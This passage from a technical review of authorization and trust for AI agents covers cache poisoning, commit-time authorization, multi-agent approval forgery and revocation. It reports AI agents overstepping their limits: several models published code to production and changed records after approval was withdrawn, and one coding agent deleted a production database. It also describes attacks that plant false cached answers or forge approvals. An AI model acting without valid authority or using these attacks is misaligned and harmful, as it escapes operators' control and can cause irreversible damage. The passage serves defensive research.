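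Small factual errors are a problem for the first assumption. Two of the paper's examples are planted answers that Sydney is Australia's capital and that water boils at 80°C at sea level. Their similarity scores against the honest openings were 0.824 and 0.827, so both would have passed LaCache's threshold of 0.70 in that setup. A threshold high enough to stop both would also reject many honest matches, since a tenth of honest matches scored below 0.734.

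An attacker can also put the harmful text after the tokens that LaCache checks. The best version of this attack succeeded in 17% of attempts. In 29 of the 34 successes, the honest answer came first and often contradicted what followed, so a careful reader might notice. But an agent might still carry out a harmful tool call at the end of an otherwise sensible answer.

LaCache does not protect privacy. Cached answers arrive faster than new ones, so an attacker may still be able to tell from the response time that someone has asked a similar question.

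Each check takes about 69 milliseconds. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that having a model judge every match before serving it reduces the benefit of caching, but LaCache limits this by generating only 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings, with the most saved when answers are long and matches are frequent. If answers average only 32 tokens and 10% of questions match, LaCache uses slightly more computing than having no cache.

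Wrongly rejecting a cached answer does little harm, because the model can answer the question instead. A cache can therefore fail closed more easily than a browser that can't reach a certificate authority. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes another defence that fails closed, sending the question to the model if the stored entry lacks the data needed to check it.

### Separate caches and exact matching

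Giving each user a separate cache stops one user's planted answer from reaching another, without having to judge what an answer means. But it gives up most of the savings from caching, which come from sharing. Zhang and colleagues also note that it takes extra storage for near-identical entries. A separate cache could still hold a bad answer if the user's own agent read a malicious web page while producing it.

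Exact matching keeps the cache shared but reuses an answer only for an identical question. An attacker would have to ask the victim's question word for word and would normally get the same answer as anyone else. Exact matching misses every rephrased question, so it suits services where many people send the same text, such as by clicking a suggested question. The match should also cover anything else the answer depended on, such as the system message and the user's permissions.

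Exact matching can fail if it relies on a weak hash. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied vLLM, a popular program for running models, which reuses partial calculations when two prompts begin with the same text. vLLM compared these openings using a weak hash, and after about 30 minutes of computing on two processor cores, the team could make different texts match every time. vLLM's developers have since fixed this.

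Adjusting a semantic cache helps less. Zhang and colleagues added a secret piece of text to every question before computing its vector, which lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. In tests by Wu and colleagues, raising the threshold τ had little effect on the success rate of attacks on GPTCache until τ exceeded 0.95. At that level, the cache would also miss many rephrased questions from honest users.

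## Checking authority again at the moment of action

An agent that pays an invoice or publishes code may be unable to undo it, so its approval must be valid at the moment it acts. Most software checks the approval earlier, when the user gives it or when the agent plans the step. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes another check, called commit-time authorization, in the same step as the action. Santos-Grueiro has since revised the proposal, which dates from July 2026.

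### Seventeen approvals that did not fit the action

The proposal starts from seventeen security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected for flaws vendors have already fixed in three agent products, thirteen in OpenClaw and two each in Cursor and Claude Code. In every case the product did something with lasting effects that a user, an allowlist or an operator's policy had not approved. In twelve cases, the approval had never covered what ran. In the other five, it had covered it at first, but a fact behind the approval changed and the approval stayed in force. Cursor's approval of a tool server by name is one of those five.

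In another of the five, when a user approved a command that ran a script, OpenClaw recorded the command but not the script's contents. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), whoever had obtained the approval could rewrite the script before it ran, and the command would still match. A first fix on 7 March 2026 made OpenClaw compare the script with a stored snapshot, but only for certain kinds of script. The next day, a maintainer's review found that this fix missed scripts run with Bun and Deno, two programs for running JavaScript. The complete fix followed on 9 March.

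OpenClaw can also send commands through a central gateway to several machines, which it calls nodes. An action sometimes waits in a queue before delivery. If the operator tightened the allowlist during that wait, the action used to run under the old rules. The gateway now checks the current allowlist when it delivers the action, as dbugs' *PT-2026-30547 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) explains. A short gap remains because the node carries out the action some time after delivery.

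In the third example, nothing changed. An operator approved a command for one node, and somebody could reuse the approval to run it on another because OpenClaw had not tied the approval to a particular machine. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes the fix, which stores the node's ID with the approval and rejects any other node. In a similar Claude Code flaw, a malicious project could skip the trust dialog by pointing to a folder the user already trusted, according to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026).

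The five approvals that stayed in force after a change were stale records, and checking again just before the action could have caught them. Rechecking the same record would not have caught the other twelve, because the record lacked necessary information, such as the node's ID or the command's full arguments. Vendors seem to make the same distinction, since they classified four of the five as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws and none of the twelve.

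The seventeen advisories show that vendors have been repairing the problem one fact at a time. They don't show how common such failures are, because most concern one product, and Santos-Grueiro chose the selection rules and assigned the categories. Toolkits for building agents have the same gaps. LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, both carry out an approved action without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each approval to a fingerprint of the action's arguments, which covers one of the gaps. The problem predates AI agents. Jenkins, an older tool for building software, once let users rerun a script after an administrator had withdrawn its approval.

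### One complete justification

Commit-time authorization replaces these separate fixes with one rule. At the instant an action takes effect, at least one complete justification for it must hold. A justification has five parts:

- a live grant, meaning an approval for this exact action that nobody has withdrawn
- current premises, the facts on which the approval depends, such as the version of a file
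- finished dependencies, any steps that had to come first
- a match between the request and the approved target, operation and content
- a permitted path, meaning that nobody has cancelled the branch of the workflow making the request

A policy sets out which parts each kind of action needs. The grant and the match are always compulsory.

The premises behind an approval are easy to overlook because they can become false without anyone withdrawing the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. Nobody has revoked the approval, but it should no longer authorize the payment.

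Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced a failure of this kind with a live coding agent. One session read a file and queued a change for approval. Meanwhile, a second session got approval for its own change to the same file and saved it. When the first session's change was approved, it overwrote the newer version. The software had checked who was asking, which file they wanted to change and whether they had permission, but not whether the file was still the version the first session had read.

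This happened in the only live run that reached that point, so it shows only that the failure is possible. In a larger controlled test, comparing file versions before each write blocked all 160 conflicting changes and let through all 140 valid ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a time limit could not replace this comparison, because a short limit would reject changes that a person took time to review and a long one would allow conflicts between edits made seconds apart.

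### Why two half-valid approvals don't add up

Suppose an agent is about to change the status of a support ticket. The ticket's owner gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. Someone then edited the ticket, creating version 8. The owner gave approval 4 for version 8 and later withdrew it, but never withdrew approval 3.

| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no |
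| Approval 4 | no | yes |

A program that checks each column separately could easily get this wrong. It would find a live approval in the first column and an approval for version 8 in the second, and let the change through. Both facts are true and current, but nobody has a live approval for changing version 8, because the only person who considered that version changed their mind.

The rule instead requires a single row with "yes" in every column. One justification must satisfy every condition, and combining several that each satisfy only some is not enough. Neither row qualifies, so the change fails.

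To enforce this, each service signs its statement together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. A statement about approval 4 then can't fill a gap in approval 3. Santos-Grueiro built a test case in LangChain that mixed two approvals. The software rejected it, but the change went through when the identifier check was removed. Every example of this failure is artificial, and none of the seventeen advisories describes it. The risk should grow as approvals, file versions and workflow steps come from separate services, because a program then has to combine the facts.

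Requiring only one complete justification also avoids needless refusals. If two managers approve a change and one later withdraws approval, the other's is enough. If approval 4 were still live, the agent could use it even though approval 3 is out of date.

The choice of premises can still cause needless refusals. In some of the tests, an approval covered the whole ticket at a particular version, so an edit to a field unrelated to the request invalidated it. This also happened without any outside change, because all five models Santos-Grueiro tested sometimes sent two approved changes together, and the first created a new version that invalidated the approval for the second. Limiting premises to the facts that mattered for each action avoided such refusals in a separate set of nine harmless cases.

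### Telling the agent instead

Santos-Grueiro used 18 tasks to test a simpler approach, telling the agent when an approval changes and relying on it to stop. The agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others it got a notice with the result of its preparation, and in the rest it had a tool for looking up the current status.

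The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action. Each setting had 36 runs. Anthropic's service refused some of Fable's requests under its cybersecurity rules, so Fable's figures cover only the runs it answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
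| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The "no signal" column overstates how careless the models were, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT still completed 8 of those tasks without authority and Gemma completed 13.

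Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did worse, largely because in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT almost as much as a notice did, because GPT used it in nearly every run. Sonnet used it in a third of runs and still completed 22 tasks without authority.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, the agent received an explicit label marking its information as still valid or not, and had to act or abort. GPT acted on only 4 of 215 invalid cases, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. It would have checked again before acting, but the test didn't allow that, so it might do better in ordinary use. Qwen, by contrast, acted on 207 of the 215 invalid cases.

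Even the best model can't react to a change in the facts that comes after its last turn. With LangChain's approval feature, the model requests an action, a person approves it later, and the software then carries it out without consulting the model again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during that wait in 23 runs, and the software went on to make 28 changes, all without authority. A check inside the software refused all 28 in matching runs.

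### Good code, published without permission

A more realistic test used OpenHands. Each agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test the fix and publish it. A separate release service held one approval for production, the version real users would get, and another for staging, a trial copy. The instructions told the agent to publish to staging if it lost approval for production.

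In some runs the release service withdrew the production approval without telling the agent. When the service then checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without approval in all 12 runs. With commit-time authorization, they published nothing to production in 12 similar runs. After the refusal, they switched to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. The check still allowed all 12 runs with a live approval to publish to production as intended.

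None of the three models looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when they had approval, so their results provide little evidence about the check.

All the code that GPT, Fable and Sonnet published passed its tests, including the code they had no permission to publish. A company that judged its agents by finished tasks and passing tests would have seen nothing wrong. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, all five models also made changes after the customer's approval had been withdrawn, though Qwen did so only once. The official scoring gave these runs full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

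### When the approval is kept somewhere else

A service that stores both a ticket and its approvals can check the approvals and change the ticket in one indivisible step. But companies often keep approvals in a separate system, and the ticket service can't stop them from changing there while it updates the ticket.

A reservation avoids this problem. Just before the action, the approval service checks the justification and issues a permit for that exact change to that exact version of the ticket. The permit works once and expires soon. The ticket service makes the change and uses up the permit in a single step.

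Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks on 300 requests in which the ticket itself never changed. The table shows what happened after somebody withdrew the approval.

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn between the check and the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | change goes through | change goes through |
| Ticket version only | change goes through | change goes through |
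| Approval and ticket checked again, then changed | blocked | change goes through |
| Reservation | blocked | blocked |

Checking again just before the change shortens the gap but doesn't close it. In the last row, the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued the reservation, so the service refused to issue it.

A change can still go through if the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, because the ticket service accepts the reservation without contacting the approval service. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock and set it to expire at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation through tick 12 and refused it from tick 13.

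The longest possible delay between issuing a reservation and using it is

lifetime of the reservation + 2 × the clock error

where the clock error is the most by which either service's clock can be wrong. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, an old approval could count for at most 1.002 seconds. Short-lived certificates limit the harm from a stolen key in the same way, although they do so over days. An owner who needs withdrawal to take effect at once would need reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a way for both services to commit the change together.

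Very short reservations can expire before workers use them. In one test, 16 workers shared one client program, the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost none of the workers finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and over 95% finished in time. A longer lifetime doesn't help when 16 workers try to change the same ticket, because the first change creates a new version and the other 15 reservations no longer match it.

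The checks are quick. CommitGate, the program that looks for a complete justification, had a typical time for the first check that was 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program applying the same policy to the same evidence. This difference measures the time added by CommitGate's general design, not the time taken by checking itself. The whole process, including issuing and using the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would add about 3% to the 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between one tool call and the next.

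### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved that the method works in a mathematical model, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the model, CommitGate never combines parts of different justifications, every action has a valid justification at the instant it takes effect, and a reservation works only once. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- Every protected action goes through the service that does the final check.
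- That service checks and acts in one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The services that issue approvals and other statements are honest, never reuse an identifier, and record the version for which each approval was given.
- For the time limit on reservations, the clocks agree within a known margin.

The proofs don't cover the actual Python programs, crash recovery or policy changes. The two prototypes with separate approval and ticket services don't fully meet the assumption about recorded versions, so the strongest result doesn't apply to them.

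The assumption about the policy is probably the hardest to meet, since someone has to think of every relevant fact in advance. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) suggests what happens when some facts are left out. Shu's method also checks an action against the current state just before it takes effect. In one test, 4,403 of 10,302 proposed actions had become invalid after approval. The full check blocked all the invalid actions and allowed all the valid ones. Checking only the action let through 61% of the invalid ones, and checking only the surrounding permissions let through 39%.

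Shu then tried the method on 3,460 scenarios written by other researchers to test their own system, CONTINUITY. The method stopped all 1,200 attacks that altered a fact it checked. Shu counted repeated use of old permits separately, and the method handled those cases correctly too. But 25% of all 2,560 attacks got through. The scenarios included facts that Shu's check didn't cover, such as where data had come from.

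CONTINUITY stopped every attack, though its designers had written the scenarios. A reconstruction of CommitGuard let through 44.5% of attacks. Santos-Grueiro treats the CommitGuard result as a test of commit-time authorization and objects that Shu used a different policy and a different final check. Shu and Santos-Grueiro may both be right, because the same method gives different results when it checks a different list of facts. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, CONTINUITY detected a withdrawn approval but allowed a permit for version 7 of a ticket to be used to change version 8.

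A check can also cover too much. An early version of Shu's method required the approval to keep the same internal ID. The other system sometimes issued a new ID for an otherwise identical approval, so the check blocked legitimate actions. Shu changed the check to compare what the approval allowed and for whom.

### Approvals passed between agents

In the cases so far, a person or a policy gave the approval. In many pipelines, one AI agent approves another's actions, and the approval is only as reliable as the agent that gives it. This can lead to what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged component gets a more privileged one to misuse its authority.

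In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which looks up information. A Validator then reviews the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The team wrote 60 tasks, including 24 unsafe ones that should never have reached the database.

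In the main attack, the Validator was compromised and forged an approval for every task. Without further protection, the Executor accepted every approval and carried out every unsafe task in all three rounds of testing. The team then gave the Executor two checks. One required a signed token, a coded permit valid only once and for one task. The other looked up the action in a separate policy, without relying on the Validator's output. With both checks, the Executor carried out none of the unsafe tasks, even though the Validator kept approving them.

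To find out which check was responsible, the team tested them separately against an attacker who had the key for signing tokens:

| What the Executor checked | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Separate policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

An attacker with the key could sign a valid token for a forbidden action, because a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action is allowed. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key, though Safin and colleagues didn't test this. Santos-Grueiro's proofs have the same weakness because they rely on the signer being honest. A separate policy covers the case of a dishonest signer, provided the compromised agent can't edit that policy.

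The 100% and 0% are weaker evidence than they appear. The team replaced the Validator with a short program that always forged an approval, so the 100% was built into the design and doesn't measure how often a real model would be fooled. The first version of the policy was a copy of the team's own list of safe and unsafe tasks, so it could hardly fail. A second policy, written by hand without the list, also stopped everything. But the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the policy matched the list on all 60 tasks, which is unlikely to happen in a real company. The experiment used one model, Gemma 4 31B, in one pipeline, and the team ran the comparison in the table only once.

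A second attack better shows how a real model behaves, because the Validator was a working model. The forged approval was in a document that the Researcher had found. The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the extra checks. However, the forged approval made it so cautious that it also blocked about half of the safe tasks. The forgery was obvious, and a subtler one might have worked better.

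The team reduced this problem by adding another agent, which deleted claims of earlier approval before the Validator read them. The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The Validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's checks stopped those.

A pipeline can mislead its own agents even when nobody forges anything. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summaries and memory notes often keep the claim that an action is authorized but drop the warning that nobody has verified it.

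### Shortening the gap

All these methods need a service that can check and act in a single step, which many services can't do. An agent that uses a web browser, for example, usually can't stop a page from changing while it clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) tested a partial solution, in which the software checks for relevant changes to the page immediately before each action. This blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated and caused almost no delay, but the page could still change in the instant between the check and the click.

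In 2025, Lilienthal and Hong tried to address the gap from the agent's side. They tested three defences on TOCTOU-Bench, their set of 66 tasks. The simplest rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and rely on it later. It reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice.

Another defence looked for risky pairs of tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting. It detected only 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% of those the agent produced itself. It assessed the tools only by their descriptions and had no information about the user's request.

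The third defence joined such pairs into a single tool, so that the agent no longer reasoned between the two steps. This cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. If changes come at random times, one will rarely fall within so short a gap. But the joined tool works only for pairs the watcher has recognised, and the watcher recognised few of them.

With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a risky sequence fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be due to chance.

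## How long and how widely a trust record should hold

Checking every action just before it happens takes time, money or somebody's attention. Most systems will therefore continue to store some approvals, and their designers must decide how long each one lasts and what it covers.

### Four ways to end trust

A trust record can expire after a fixed lifetime, or somebody can revoke it earlier. Software can also cancel it automatically when a fact it was based on changes, or accept it only once.

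| Method | What it needs | Stale record | Poisoned record | Record bound to the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | a reliable clock and a real recheck at renewal | stops it, but late | stops it if the recheck would reject it | little help |
| Revocation | someone who notices the problem, and a message that reaches every copy | stops it once noticed | stops it once noticed | stops it, along with its honest uses |
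| Automatic invalidation | software that can observe the right fact | stops it quickly | usually misses it | misses it |
| Single use | a new approval for each action, and a list of those already used | prevents later uses | one action per forgery | one action per approval |

A fixed lifetime ends a bad trust record even if nobody notices the problem, which is a large part of the case for 47-day certificates. But renewal has to include rechecking the evidence. Ghost domains and false memories outlasted their time limits because a refresh or an ordinary use restarted the countdown. Some reputation scores apply a lifetime gradually by giving older evidence less weight.

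Revocation can be much faster, but it can't begin until somebody discovers the problem. It can also remove too much when a record is bound to the wrong thing. Removing amazonaws.com from Salesforce's allowlist, for example, would also have blocked any legitimate images stored there.

Automatic invalidation works best against stale records. Codex does this by comparing a hook with the hash of the version the user approved. The method usually misses poisoned records, because nothing has to change after the attacker creates them. It also fails if the software checks the wrong property. Checking for changes to a tool server's name, for example, would not have caught the attack on Cursor, which changed only the command.

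An AI agent may itself change after it receives permission to act. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks whether an old permission still holds after a change to the agent's model, memory, surrounding software or stage of work. For example, if a company approves an agent to issue refunds and later replaces its model, it has not approved the agent that now issues them. Cancelling permissions after every change would be impractical, though, because an agent's memory can change in every conversation. The paper therefore separates changes that invalidate a permission from changes that only affect how much authority the agent needs at the moment. In both cases, the user sets an upper limit on that authority that the agent cannot raise.

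A single-use approval can't turn into a standing exemption, but it can still be false. The compromised Validator in Safin and colleagues' experiment forged a new approval for every task, so limiting each approval to one use would not have stopped it.

### A simple best lifetime

A short lifetime means frequent rechecks, and a long one leaves more time for a record to be wrong. A small model shows how to balance the two. Let

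- c be the cost of one recheck
- λ be the rate per day at which the trusted thing turns harmful
- L be the loss for each day of misplaced trust
- T be the lifetime in days

One recheck every T days costs c/T a day. If the trusted thing turns harmful at a random moment between two rechecks, it stays unnoticed for T/2 days on average and causes a loss of LT/2. This happens at a rate of λ per day, so the average daily cost is

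c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The slope of the total is −c/T² + λL/2, and setting it to zero gives the cheapest lifetime:

T = √(2c / (λL))

For example, suppose a tool turns harmful once in 2,000 days on average (λ = 1/2,000) and each day of misplaced trust costs $400.

| Recheck | Best lifetime | Daily cost at that lifetime | Daily cost with a 30-day lifetime |
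|---|---|---|---|
| A person's attention, $0.50 | 2.2 days | $0.45 | $3.02 |
| Automatic, $0.001 | 2.4 hours | $0.02 | $3.00 |

Nobody knows λ precisely, but a rough estimate is good enough. The best lifetime depends on the square root of λ, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the lifetime wrong by a factor of two. Doubling or halving the best lifetime raises the daily cost by only 25%.

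In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied how long a computer should rely on its cached copy of a file before asking the server again. Their model and their tests on a working system both favored short periods. However, they considered crashes and lost messages, not attackers, who behave differently.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a recheck always finds the problem. If each recheck finds it with probability d, the average period of misplaced trust grows from T/2 to

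T × (1/d − 1/2)

Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate (d = 0.17), misplaced trust lasts about 5.4T, nearly eleven times as long as before. The best lifetime for the 50-cent recheck falls from 2.2 days to about 16 hours, and even with that shorter lifetime, the daily cost rises from $0.45 to $1.47. Asking people more often would probably make them refuse less often, which would shorten the recommended lifetime again. It would be better to improve the recheck, for instance by showing the user exactly what has changed.

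An attacker who knows the schedule can also wait until just after a recheck to act, gaining the full T days instead of half. The best lifetime is then √(c / (λL)), or about 1.6 days with the 50-cent recheck.

The model breaks down when the harm happens all at once. If a tool does $10,000 of damage the moment it turns harmful, the expected loss is $5 a day however long the trust record lasts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent in Cursor that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call to another program. No schedule of rechecks would have limited that loss. Limiting it would have required a check at the moment of action or a permission that never covered the backups.

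### Permissions that can only shrink

Scope tends to grow when one program passes a permission to another, because passing on the whole permission is easier than asking the original service for a narrower one. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a digital permit that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone, and recipients can't undo the narrowing.

1. The service that issues the permit combines a random number with a secret key to produce a code, and gives out the number and the code.
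2. To narrow the permit, the holder writes a condition, called a caveat, such as "read only". The holder computes a new code from the caveat, using the old code as the key.
3. The holder passes on the number, the caveats and the new code, and keeps the old code private.
4. When someone presents the permit, the service starts from its secret key and recomputes the whole chain. It accepts the request only if the final code matches and every caveat holds.

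A recipient who wanted to remove the last caveat would need the previous code, and can't work it out from the new one.

In the paper's example, an online forum holds a permit to read and write items 100 to 500 in a storage service. The forum gives one user a permit for item 235 alone, which works only from that user's network address and expires a week before the forum's own permit. Every caveat has to hold, so the earliest expiry date applies, as Madden (2024) points out. An agent could limit a helper in the same way, for instance to reading one file for ten minutes.

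A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, the owner of a private photo could email a link that works only for people who have just proved they belong to a certain group. The proof could also come from a service that checks for revocation, so one permit can combine a short lifetime with a live check.

Macaroons have limits. In the basic design, only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because only it has the key. A holder may forget to narrow a macaroon before passing it on, and a thief can use a stolen one unless a caveat ties it to its owner. Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them. Narrowing also does not fix a bad binding, because a macaroon limited to one file name still covers whatever somebody later writes to that file.

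### One session or one subgoal

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends narrow access as part of "zero trust", an approach that doesn't trust a user or program just for being inside an organisation's network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the older approach to an airport, where anyone past the security checkpoint can walk around the boarding area. NIST wants the area behind each checkpoint to be as small as possible.

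One of NIST's rules is that an organisation should grant access to each resource for one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task requires. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another. However, NIST accepts a check made "sometime recently" in place of one immediately before the session. It also lets each organisation decide what should trigger another check, such as elapsed time, a request for a new resource or unusual behaviour, and how to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

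A session is a natural time limit for a person's trust record because people eventually log out. An agent may keep the same session open for weeks, so limiting its trust record to one session could restrict it very little.

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ends permissions at a smaller unit, the subgoal. PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools, follows a written contract for each task. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. At first it can use only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks that the contract allows this and issues a temporary permission. The permission ends once the tests pass, and PORTICO rejects attempts to reuse it. A request to read unrelated packaging notes fails throughout because the contract doesn't cover them.

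Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never ended them. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while the other version allowed all ten. That difference follows almost directly from the design. Both versions completed the tasks equally well, which is more informative because it shows that ending the permissions early did not hinder the agent.

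Hiding options the agent could no longer use also helped. In another comparison, when PORTICO blocked the same actions but let the agent keep proposing a much wider range of actions, the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84.

All this depends on someone writing a good contract, which must list what the task may need and the event that ends each permission. Every tool call must also pass through PORTICO. The tests ran one request at a time, and a system that handled several at once would have to recheck each permission just before acting.

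### Signed lists that expire

A signature shows who wrote a document, but it stays valid after the document has been replaced by a newer one. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates, addresses this problem. Work on it began in 2009 and built on earlier research that found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux.

Suppose a publisher signs a list of current versions, discovers a dangerous flaw in one of them, and signs a new list. In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls the user's connection keeps sending the old list, so the user never learns of the fix. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends a list older than the one the user already has.

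The user's software blocks the rollback by rejecting anything older than what it has already received. The publisher's server blocks the freeze by regularly signing a short statement that identifies the newest list and soon expires. An attacker can replay the last statement only until it expires. After that, the user's software detects that something is wrong. In Red Hat's example, this statement lasts 10 days and the other signed files last 26 weeks.

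The attacker can still block updates but can't hide this for long, because missing updates eventually count as a failure. The browsers that ignored unanswered revocation queries lacked this protection, since they assumed a certificate was still valid when no reply came.

Expiry also makes revocation dependable. The Update Framework's *Security* states the principle as "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." A publisher can let another party sign certain files, and can later revoke that permission by signing a new list that omits the other party. Without expiry, a user who never receives the new list would keep trusting the old one indefinitely.

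### What research on agents has covered

Work on AI agents has given less attention to ending trust than to storing and using information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Retrieving stored information came up in 269 (62%), but authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, came up in only 72 (17%). Twenty-seven (6%) offered any way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how well a system recovered after its stored information was corrupted or what resources the recovery took.

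These counts come from a selected set of works, so they don't measure the whole field. The selection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because most of the searches were for work on authority, deletion and recovery. The share of works that dealt with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the term "authorization decay" for permissions that remain valid while the reasons for them fade. They consider expiring tokens only a partial solution because an agent's task can change long before its token expires. They also recommend limits on the number of uses, permissions restricted to one task, rechecks, and revocation triggered by particular events.

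According to Li, Khabra and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no way to limit a user's consent to particular details of a call or to revoke a permission once granted. Each product that uses the protocol has to supply its own controls for this.

### When agents have authorized other agents

Permissions are harder to revoke when agents pass them to one another. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have each authorized the same specialist agent, which passes work to a fourth agent at another company. The scheduling agent then withdraws its authorization.

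*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two ways to get this wrong. A system that cuts off the specialist and every agent below it interrupts work that the billing agent still authorizes. But if the scheduling agent had been the only source of authority, a system that could see only its own company's agents would have wrongly left the fourth agent active.

Their rule is to list every agent that some chain of permissions connects to a trusted starting point, remove the withdrawn permission, and make the list again. The agents missing from the second list lose their authority:

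agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here G is the whole network of permissions, e is the withdrawn permission, and reach gives the agents on the list. If the scheduling and billing agents withdraw their permissions at the same moment, the system has to remove both before it makes the second list. If it handled the withdrawals separately, the specialist would keep its authority because each check would still count the other permission.

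Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, so the problem arises in realistic designs. The rule kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where it still had another source of authority but a simple cutoff would have stopped it. The rule assumes that one valid authorization is enough, so it doesn't suit an action that two managers must both approve. The researchers don't specify how news of a withdrawal reaches everyone.

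Even a correct list of agents contains no information about work already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the usual signs that an agent has stopped can mislead an operator.

| What the operator sees | What may still take effect |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts a cancellation | tasks it has passed on, and actions already prepared |
| The agent's program exits | queued jobs, timers and credentials elsewhere |
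| A service revokes the agent's token | credentials derived from the token, and work already accepted |
| One provider reports nothing left to do | messages on their way between providers |

In their example, an agent queues a job and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit. A remote worker then takes the job and completes the reservation.

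Their solution first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old permission. Every service that could carry out the work then blocks actions that depend on that permission and accounts for any it has already accepted. A worker shared with another task can continue only after switching explicitly to a permission that is still valid.

The system reports the old permission's status as finished, still active, or unknown. It never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. If a provider offers no way to query or block its pending work, the status stays unknown.

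In a small test with simulated services, late work took effect in all three runs that relied only on cancelling the task or withdrawing the permission. Barriers blocked it in all four runs that used them, including one after a restart. These runs confirm that the method works as Zhu and Wang intended, but they don't measure how often late work causes trouble in practice. The method also can't undo anything a service did before installing its barrier.

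### What short and narrow trust costs

A permission that ends in the middle of a task can leave the work half finished, such as a database with only some of its records moved. Zhu and Wang reduce this problem by letting a service finish work it accepted before the barrier, although this makes withdrawing permission slower. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is awake to renew its permission, so its owner may approve everything it could need before they go to bed.

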